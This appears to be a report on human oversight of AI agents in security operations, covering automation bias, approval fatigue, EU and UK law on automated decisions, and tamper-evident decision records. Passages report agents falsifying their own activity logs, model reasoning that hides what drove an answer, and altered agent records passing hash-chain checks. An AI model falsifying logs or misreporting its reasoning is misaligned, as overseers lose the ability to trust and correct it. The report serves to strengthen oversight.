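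Analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had labelled harmless, while analysts without AI missed 17% of the same attacks. When the agent labelled harmless emails as attacks, the two groups misjudged them about equally often (54% with the agent and 48% without). The agent also helped analysts recognise harmless emails, which they judged correctly 86% of the time with it and 65% without it. Part of the effect may therefore be a change in caution, since analysts called more emails harmless, rightly or wrongly, when the agent had labelled them harmless.

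Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails that the agent calls malicious, because they mostly agree with it about the rest. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, or about three times as many under his least favourable assumptions. But when analysts checked the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, they caught 54% of the attacks that it had wrongly cleared. They would miss those attacks under his proposal.

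By a rough estimate, having analysts check the agent's "not malicious" verdicts takes about two hours of work for each extra attack caught, which many companies would consider a small amount. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's live sample were malicious. If the agent finds 80% of these, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, roughly one "not malicious" verdict in 37 is wrong. Analysts spent about 1.8 minutes on a harmless email (the paper labels its times as seconds, but the totals add up only in minutes). Checking 37 emails therefore takes a little over an hour and catches an attack about half the time.

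Anthropic found much lower detection rates among users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before running commands, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

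Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so analysts protecting their own company would probably do better than 13.6%. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier than the others, which could explain some of the decline. The drop is still large and is consistent with approval fatigue.

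Some researchers think such experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. But Bono's participants were also professionals doing a familiar task, with bonuses for accuracy, and they still missed far more attacks when the agent was wrong.

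People in other professions resist bad advice to different degrees. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 61% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The difference could come from their training or from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

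*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38 (7% of all assessments). The rate of abandoned correct judgements must have been higher among the cases where the AI was wrong. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

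### Studies of speed, use and skill

Other studies provide little evidence about whether people catch errors. In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of AI users reported cutting investigation time by at least a quarter, but a team can save time by checking less. Thirty per cent said that the AI's conclusions matched those of experienced analysts at least 90% of the time. That would be useful evidence if the analysts had reached their conclusions before seeing the AI's, but automation bias would raise the figure if they saw the AI's first.

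In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues studied 45 analysts at the security company eSentire, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked for help with commands, typically to find out what a command does, and in 22% they asked for help with writing. They asked for a direct answer in only 4%, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept the final judgement for themselves.

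eSentire's analysts had little alternative to making the decisions themselves. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and policy barred analysts from entering confidential data, so it could rarely have judged a whole alert. The researchers also didn't assess whether GPT-4's answers were right. An analyst who asks what a command does and gets a wrong explanation may make a bad decision despite having full authority over it.

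The evidence on skill is mixed. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared his profession's future to the decline of map reading and predicted a SOC that can't function without its models. However, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that people who had worked with a language model on phishing or intrusion detection did better when they later worked alone. The study had 58 participants, focused on non-experts, and did not measure the effects of years of use.

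Experts who work with AI may become less skilled at working without it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. A SOC can reduce the risk by having each analyst investigate some alerts every week without the agent.

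Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring human approval can then make a flawed system look safe, and the blame falls on the person who approved its output. Before agencies deploy an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it. A SOC could meet the second demand fairly easily by measuring how many wrong proposals its analysts catch. Bono's analysts caught more than half of the attacks that the agent had cleared, so human review can be worth having. But a company shouldn't assume that its own reviewers do as well.

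### Designing the approval

An approval screen should let the analyst check the proposal against something other than the agent's own account. In Bono's trial, the false verdicts came with plausible reasons, and an engineer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues observed that language models can reason well towards a wrong answer. The screen should therefore show the login records and any facts that count against the proposal, such as a deadline that would explain why the clerk was working at night. Analysts at eSentire preferred evidence and context to direct answers, according to the *AI cybersecurity study* by CSIRO, the Australian research agency. But this preference doesn't prove that they would catch more errors with evidence, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there have been few experiments on how such displays affect analysts' decisions.

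There is better evidence for asking the analyst to judge a case before she sees the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think first, including this one. Participants followed wrong advice less often than when they saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, although they liked these designs less. Singh and colleagues warn that such methods can also make people ignore good advice. Nor does the method fully protect against wrong advice. The medical experts had all made their own estimates first, and the AI's advice still led them to abandon 38 correct ones. The method also takes time, so the owner might use it only for actions that are hard to undo and for the random sample of closures.

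The owner can plant wrong proposals among the real ones to check whether reviewers are paying attention, and this may also help them stay attentive. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage partly for this reason. An analyst who hasn't seen a wrong proposal for a month may well stop expecting one, although assessing an alert is different from searching an image.

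If 2% of the team's 360 daily reviews are planted, the team gets about 140 results in 20 working days. If the analysts catch 70% of the planted cases, the owner will know their true catch rate to within about eight percentage points. Each analyst would see only about 14 planted cases, which gives a margin of error of 24 points, far too wide for judging individuals. Staff should know that the team plants cases, and the software must ensure that approving a planted proposal changes nothing.

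Asking the analyst for a reason can help if giving one takes some work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Letting the analyst pick "looks suspicious" from a menu would probably achieve nothing. She should have to name the record that convinced her, whether she approves or rejects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, so a form that requires an explanation only for rejections encourages approval.

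For steps that nobody can undo, the company can require two people. Some SOCs already do this with playbooks, according to Thurner and colleagues. If each reviewer misses 46% of wrong proposals and their errors are independent, 21% of wrong proposals will get past both. But two people who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same mistake, and Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams too. The second reviewer should start from the raw records without seeing the first one's answer. She could also come from another department, so that she knows something the first doesn't.

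The most direct way to address approval fatigue is to limit how many requests each analyst reviews. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each request can handle 36 in six hours. Further requests should go to a colleague or to the owner's chosen default, so that she doesn't rush her reviews. No study described here tested such a limit, and it won't be enough on its own, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

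Combining small requests into a larger one may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since some may just want a different plan. An analyst could approve one plan to contain an intruder instead of 15 separate commands, provided that the agent has to ask again before doing anything outside the plan.

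### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The EU's data protection authorities said in their guidelines on automated decisions that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

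The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains.

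The closest parallel in security is an outside SOC provider whose AI rates a customer's employees as threats. If the customer suspends nearly everyone the AI rates as a high threat, an employee could argue that the rating was the real decision. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove this, because reviewers should often agree with an accurate AI. But the customer would have a weak defence if it couldn't point to any rejected proposals or say what its reviewers looked at.

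UK law has diverged from this. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026 and are more permissive. They allow most automated decisions with safeguards, such as the right to contest the result. They define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that phrase in its consultation draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. She must review every decision about a person before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, and designing the system doesn't count. Under this test, an automatic decision made under a standing delegation isn't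 a human decision, even though the owner properly authorised it. The company then needs the legal safeguards as well as a named owner.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system (Article 14). Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). Being aware of automation bias offers little protection if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent it. The duty to provide support is more useful, since a supervisor who leaves a reviewer 48 seconds for each alert is hardly providing that support.

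Most SOC tools probably fall outside these articles. The Act treats AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't qualify as safety components. Security products can still fall under the Act's other high-risk categories. One covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats could be high-risk. An amendment postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

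### Suspending the clerk's account

Suppose the wholesaler's agent suspends the payroll clerk's account at 2:20 a.m. without human approval. It has used personal data to assess her behaviour and location, which the GDPR calls profiling. A playbook that locks any account after ten wrong passwords only applies a simple rule set by a person, and in the UK the ICO doesn't regard that as a separate decision by the system.

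Whether the suspension affects her significantly depends mostly on how long it lasts. Half an hour in the middle of the night hardly matters, but a week without access could cost an hourly worker her pay or lead to a disciplinary case. The ICO says that automatically freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision. It also advises companies to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected.

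In the EU, a long automatic suspension would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Consent is one exception, but an employee can rarely consent freely to something her employer wants. Recital 71 mentions the security of a service as a possible reason for automated decisions, but only where EU or national law authorises them. A review the next morning wouldn't make the original suspension a human decision, though it would shorten the harm.

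The wholesaler can avoid most of these problems by separating the urgent step from the lasting one. The head of security operations could permit the agent to end the clerk's sessions and block new logins for 30 minutes. Within that time, an analyst decides whether to suspend the account. She first sees the login records, the clerk's earlier night work and the payroll calendar. She enters her own view before seeing the agent's rating, then names the record on which she based her decision. She also phones the clerk on the number in the staff directory, because an intruder could have changed the number in the clerk's account.

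If the analyst wants the suspension to continue into the working day, the payroll manager has to agree, since he knows whose salaries depend on the clerk. The clerk should receive a message at her private address with the reason for the suspension and the telephone number of someone who has the authority to lift it without asking the agent to reconsider.

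## Recording decisions and checking them later

The clerk can phone someone who will lift the suspension. But if she goes to a tribunal six months later, the company will have to explain why it suspended her. By then the analyst may have left, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The company can answer only if somebody recorded enough at the time for an outsider to reconstruct the decision.

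### What an outsider needs

In Cribl's view, an organisation needs to be able to trace the model's recommendation, the change that followed, and the name of the approver with the time of approval. That is a sensible minimum, but an investigator with only those facts can't tell whether the approver knew of a better option or had the authority to approve.

*Brain API* (2026), which describes a system that controls what agents may do, lists six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards. It reports that an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests was enough to answer two of them, while a fuller record that also listed the options considered was enough to answer all six. The result was nearly certain in advance, because the system's developers chose the questions themselves and two of the six concern alternatives, which the ordinary log never contains. The test is still a reminder that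 nobody can recover the rejected options later if the system doesn't save them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record of the acting account alone can't show on whose authority the account acted. If the wholesaler's log shows only that "pipeline-agent-3" changed a filter, an investigator also needs the standing delegation that allowed the change and the name of the person who signed the delegation.

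Many companies have most of these facts somewhere. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, with which settings, and who approved it, but this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. The paper proposes a single audit trail that links each technical version to its approvals, exceptions and limits on use.

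### A record for the DNS sample

Suppose an AI assistant at the wholesaler proposes to keep a random 5% of all DNS records. The head of security operations accepts part of the proposal, and the company files this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | On 4 May the pipeline assistant proposed keeping a random 5% of all DNS records |
| Data behind it | Record counts for April (3 million a day), active detection rules, searches from the past 90 days; no investigation files |
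| Versions | Assistant's model 4.2, its instructions version 17, pipeline configuration 212 |
| Alternatives | (a) Keep everything; (b) hourly summaries; (c) the proposal; (d) sample 5%, but also keep each laptop's first lookup of every name each day |
| Tests | 100 replays of an old malware case. With (c), 71 runs kept some trace and 5 kept the first lookup. With (d), all 100 kept both |
| Decision and reason | (d), for office laptops only, because investigators must be able to date an infection. All server records stay |
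| Known loss | Number and timing of a laptop's repeated lookups within a day. One detection rule counts these, so it now runs before the sampling |
| Change | Configuration 213 replaces 212. Expected volume: 1 million records a day |
| Reviewer | Peter Lund, senior investigator, 7 May, for configuration 213 |
| Approval and authority | Karin Holt, head of security operations, 8 May, for configuration 213, as owner of decisions to discard records (responsibility table, version 6) |
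| Release | 100 laptops on 11 May, all 2,000 on 18 May |
| Expiry | 31 October. Unless Holt renews it, the pipeline keeps every DNS record |
| Way back | The on-call engineer restores 212 (12 minutes in a rehearsal on 6 May). The full copy holds discarded records for 14 days |
| Result on 17 June | 1.1 million records a day. All test lookups arrived as expected |

The filter Holt approved differs from the one the assistant proposed, so an outsider can see that she didn't simply accept the proposal. The known loss is easy to leave out because people don't like to write down what a project will destroy, but recording it will save an investigator hours of searching for records that no longer exist. The last row comes from ordinary IT practice. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, for example, requires a note of a change's result as well as its approval.

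The record also shows that the filter saves only about one gigabyte a day out of 36, at 500 bytes a record. Holt may well decide in October that this saving doesn't justify keeping the filter.

A record like this might take an hour, so it suits changes that an owner has to approve herself. For a closed alert, software can fill in nearly everything, and the analyst adds only her reason. The record should contain as little personal data as possible, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) advises. For example, a case number can replace the clerk's name.

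The wholesaler should keep the record for longer than the data it describes. If it stores DNS logs for a year, someone may need to understand a gap in them up to a year after the filter ends. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires those logs to be kept for only six months at minimum. Most SOC tools probably fall outside these rules. Companies in IBM's study took roughly six months on average to identify a breach, so logs kept for the minimum period could expire just as someone starts to look for them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that logs of inputs, outputs and errors can miss failures of delegation and oversight. For example, a log can appear to be in order even if an analyst approves everything in four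 seconds.

### Who writes the record

Extreme Networks' *Beyond Human in the Loop*, a blog post by a networking equipment vendor, distinguishes attribution (who was involved) from provenance (what happened). "Approved by Karin Holt" is attribution. Provenance includes the data the assistant had, the limits it worked under, the alternatives, and the change that took effect. A company can have a record of everyone involved in a change and still be unable to reconstruct what happened.

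Recording a decision and checking it later both depend on who or what wrote the log entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March the agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its own log contains a confirmation under an employee's account. But the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. To prove the claim, the firm would have to match every outgoing email to a permission naming its recipient and attachment.

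The wholesaler can borrow two rules from this. An approval should cover one exact version, so if an engineer edits configuration 213 after Holt approved it, her approval lapses. And a system the assistant can't write to should record the approval. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in July, agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs, which makes the second rule more pressing.

Security teams often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, so that later edits show up. It does nothing against an entry that was false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, changed the software around a coding agent so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified all 28 records. They also examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that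 keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. (A language model made these judgements, and another vendor's model agreed on 15 of the 16.)

Careful reading misses many alterations. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, human reviewers noticed 37% of the alterations. One model caught 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. The researchers did far better by comparing the records with a second log kept outside the agent's software. They detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The agents were fixing software, and a SOC has messier systems, but it often has the second log already. If an agent reports that it suspended the clerk's account at 2:20, the identity system should have its own entry for that minute.

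Somebody also has to be responsible for this trail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping records coherent across several agents to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. At the wholesaler, that operator may be the vendor. If so, the contract should give the wholesaler a copy of the records.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

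An AI agent can write a fluent account of its reasons, and people may be tempted to record that account as the explanation for a decision. In *The Reasoning Revolution*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Seifried (2025) argues that saved AI conversations finally let people read why something happened. A colleague asked him about a database entry that Seifried had forgotten making. The database's log showed which access key had created it, which led him to his AI conversations. They contained his request and the model's reasoning, and the search took minutes instead of hours.

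The log is good evidence of what Seifried wanted, because he typed those words himself, but the model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which models' written reasoning left out what had determined the answer. In one, researchers planted an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of memorised lookup, but when asked how, it described the school method of carrying the one. These are older models, and Barez and colleagues mention a warning that planted-answer tests can overstate the problem. Even so, the reason a model writes down may have had nothing to do with its verdict.

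A team can test the reason an agent gives for a decision, so the explanation is worth keeping as a list of claims to check. Suppose the agent closes the clerk's alert "because she often works at night". An engineer removes the earlier night logins from the input and runs the agent again, perhaps 20 times, since its answers vary. If it still closes the alert nearly every time, her night work probably wasn't the reason. The test needs the original input and the same model version, so both are worth storing, though the test becomes impossible once the vendor retires the model.

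### From proposal to release

NIST's catalogue of security controls has long required organisations to review, approve and document changes to their systems, and to keep the records. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the text. For a telemetry pipeline, the practical way to do this is to treat the configuration like program code and keep every filter, mapping and route as text in a repository, which saves each version with its author, time and reason. Arora advises buyers to insist that they can export every rule in readable form, which the team needs in order to store the rules in the repository.

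Versioning ties each edit to an account, but an agent and an engineer may share that account. Someone can also change the running system through the vendor's web page without updating the repository. A nightly comparison of the running system with the repository would catch this. It would not have caught the file-server case, where the vendor's labelling model changed while the configuration stayed the same, so the configuration should also specify the model version and block any other.

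The repository can then require a particular reviewer for each kind of data. At the wholesaler, the senior investigator would review changes to the DNS folder, and a data governance analyst would review changes to the masking folder. The software blocks each change until that person approves it. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* lists this option, along with flagging overdue approvals. The requirement becomes a formality when the reviewer is a group of 30 people, when an administrator can override the block, or when an AI submits 40 files at once and the investigator reads two. The team can limit the size of a change and report every override to the owner.

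Automated tests run before anyone approves a change. They keep a person responsible only if someone has chosen what the tests must check, and they miss faults without warning when all the test cases have the same gap. CrowdStrike had 12 automated test cases for the type of pattern that later crashed its customers' computers, and all 12 had a wildcard in the field that caused the crash. At the wholesaler, the senior investigator should choose the past cases that a new filter has to pass, and add one after every incident in which logs turn out to be missing.

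A staged release sends a change to a few machines first. CrowdStrike's new stages each include a waiting period to gather data. If a timer then advances the release, nobody decides whether it should continue. Holt's record could therefore name the person who compares the counts on 15 May and decides whether the other 1,900 laptops get the change.

Rollback needs a named person with the authority to start it at night. It is only a formality if the team restores the old filter and marks the problem as solved without recovering the records that the new filter discarded.

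### How many closures to check

These steps work for changes, which may happen a few times a week. An agent that closes alerts makes thousands of decisions a day, so the team can check only a sample.

Suppose the agent closes 4,000 alerts a day, and the team checks 300 at random and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 40 wrong closures a day. This is because if a share p of closures is wrong, the chance of 300 clean checks is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. When every check is clean, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so getting it down to 0.1%, or four wrong closures a day, takes about 3,000 clean checks. If the team finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

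Even 1% may be a poor result, because real attacks are rare. If eight of the 4,000 closed alerts were attacks, a random check of 300 would miss all eight about 55% of the time.

The arithmetic also holds only if the checker recognises every error she sees. In the phishing trial, Bono's analysts caught only 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. At that detection rate, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.8%, or 74 closures a day. Analysts who worked without the agent caught 83%, which would lower the limit to 1.2%. This is a further reason to have auditors judge each closure before they see the verdict.

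At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks take 500 hours. The ten analysts in the earlier example have time for 80 checks a day in total, so they would need 38 working days. The agent has to stay the same during that time. If the vendor releases a new model in the fifth week, the analysts have to start the count again.

With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their effort on harmless cases. Suppose 200 of the day's 4,000 closures involve payment servers or administrators' accounts. The table shows how many wrong closures each group could still contain, at 95% confidence for that group, if reviewers find no errors in the closures they check.

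| How the team divides 300 checks | Possible errors among 200 high-risk closures | Possible errors among 3,800 others |
|---|---|---|
| At random (about 15 and 285) | 34 | 38 |
| 150 and 150 | 2 | 73 |
| 200 and 100 | 0 | 110 |

The owner should sample the high-risk group more heavily when a mistake there costs much more, as it does here. If a missed attack on a payment server costs $500,000 and a missed routine scan costs $1,000, cutting the possible errors in the high-risk group from 34 to 2 is easily worth 35 more among the scans. If the costs were similar, the random sample would be better. She should define the groups by the machine or account involved. If she used the agent's own severity rating, an attack wrongly rated low would go into the group the team hardly checks.

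When a team samples high-risk closures more heavily than others, it calculates the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all closures. Suppose high-risk closures make up 5% of the total, and the team finds three errors in 150 high-risk checks and none in 150 others. The estimated overall rate is 2% of 5%, or 0.1%, rather than the 1% it would get by dividing three errors by 300 checks.

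### Checks that repeat

Someone has to notice when a delegation is due to expire. *Who Can Say No?* cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, and only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting agents down. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the numbers as rough. The wholesaler could send each owner a monthly list of the delegations that expire in the next 30 days, with the predicted and actual results side by side. If Holt has renewed everything on her list for two years without changing a limit, someone should talk to her about it.

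When an owner leaves, the personnel system should trigger the handover, since the security team may hear about the departure late. Her successor has to sign each delegation again after reading its record. Someone who inherits 60 delegations in one afternoon will probably sign without reading, so the company should suspend the ones that can destroy evidence and have the successor review those first.

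Decision records make alarms on falling log volume more useful. Holt's record gives an expected volume of 1 million DNS records a day, so the team can set an alarm to fire at 800,000. An alarm still set for 3 million would have gone off on the first day, and someone would have switched it off by the second. If volume drops and no record explains it, the team has found either a fault or a change that nobody decided to make. The alarm should go to the senior investigator, because the people who pay for storage will welcome the drop and may not investigate it.

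After an incident, the team should find out who made the decision behind each missing log and each alert that software closed. It looks for the record, then applies the four-part test for a decision to the person named there. Sometimes it will not find an answer. Zhao uses the verdict "undecidable" when a necessary record is lost, and asks the auditor to name the missing record so that the team learns what to start recording. Using this verdict is more honest than assuming that nobody approved the change. If the team in Cribl's story had held such a review, it might at least have learned whether anyone had told the agent that it could touch DNS.

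### The cost, and the charge of paperwork

If an analyst's ten minutes cost $20, as in the earlier example, 80 checks a day cost $32,000 over 20 working days. Twenty decision records a month, at an hour each, cost about $2,400. Since checking costs far more, a company that wants to save money should first ask which closures need sampling.

A sceptic would say that people will fill in forms that nobody reads, and there is evidence for this. *Implementing technology change*, by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, analysed over a million changes that financial firms made to their systems in 2019. Approval boards accepted over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Even so, 3.8% of major changes led to incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. *Streamlining change approval*, by DORA, a software delivery research programme unrelated to the EU regulation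 of the same name, is more critical of formal approval. DORA's 2019 survey found no evidence that formal approval by outsiders lowers the failure rate. It also found that such approval slows teams down, so they release larger and riskier batches.

The FCA's figures are weaker evidence against approval than they look. Major changes are harder, and they might have failed more often without a board. A board may also accept 90% of proposals because staff withdraw the bad ones beforehand. The regulator found some support for governance too: firms whose arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents per change, though those firms may simply be better run.

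DORA objects to distant committees. It recommends that a colleague review each change, that the development platform record the review, and that automatic tests catch what people miss, which is close to the process described above. Both sources also favour small, frequent changes. But both cover software in general and mostly count visible failures, so a filter that discards DNS logs would have counted as a successful change in either study. Dai and colleagues show that a second log exposes false records, but none of these studies measured whether companies that keep decision records lose fewer logs or miss fewer attacks.

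Because the evidence is so limited, the wholesaler should keep full records only for changes that can destroy evidence or stop the business. After a year, it can check which fields anyone has used in an investigation, renewal or rollback, and drop the rest.
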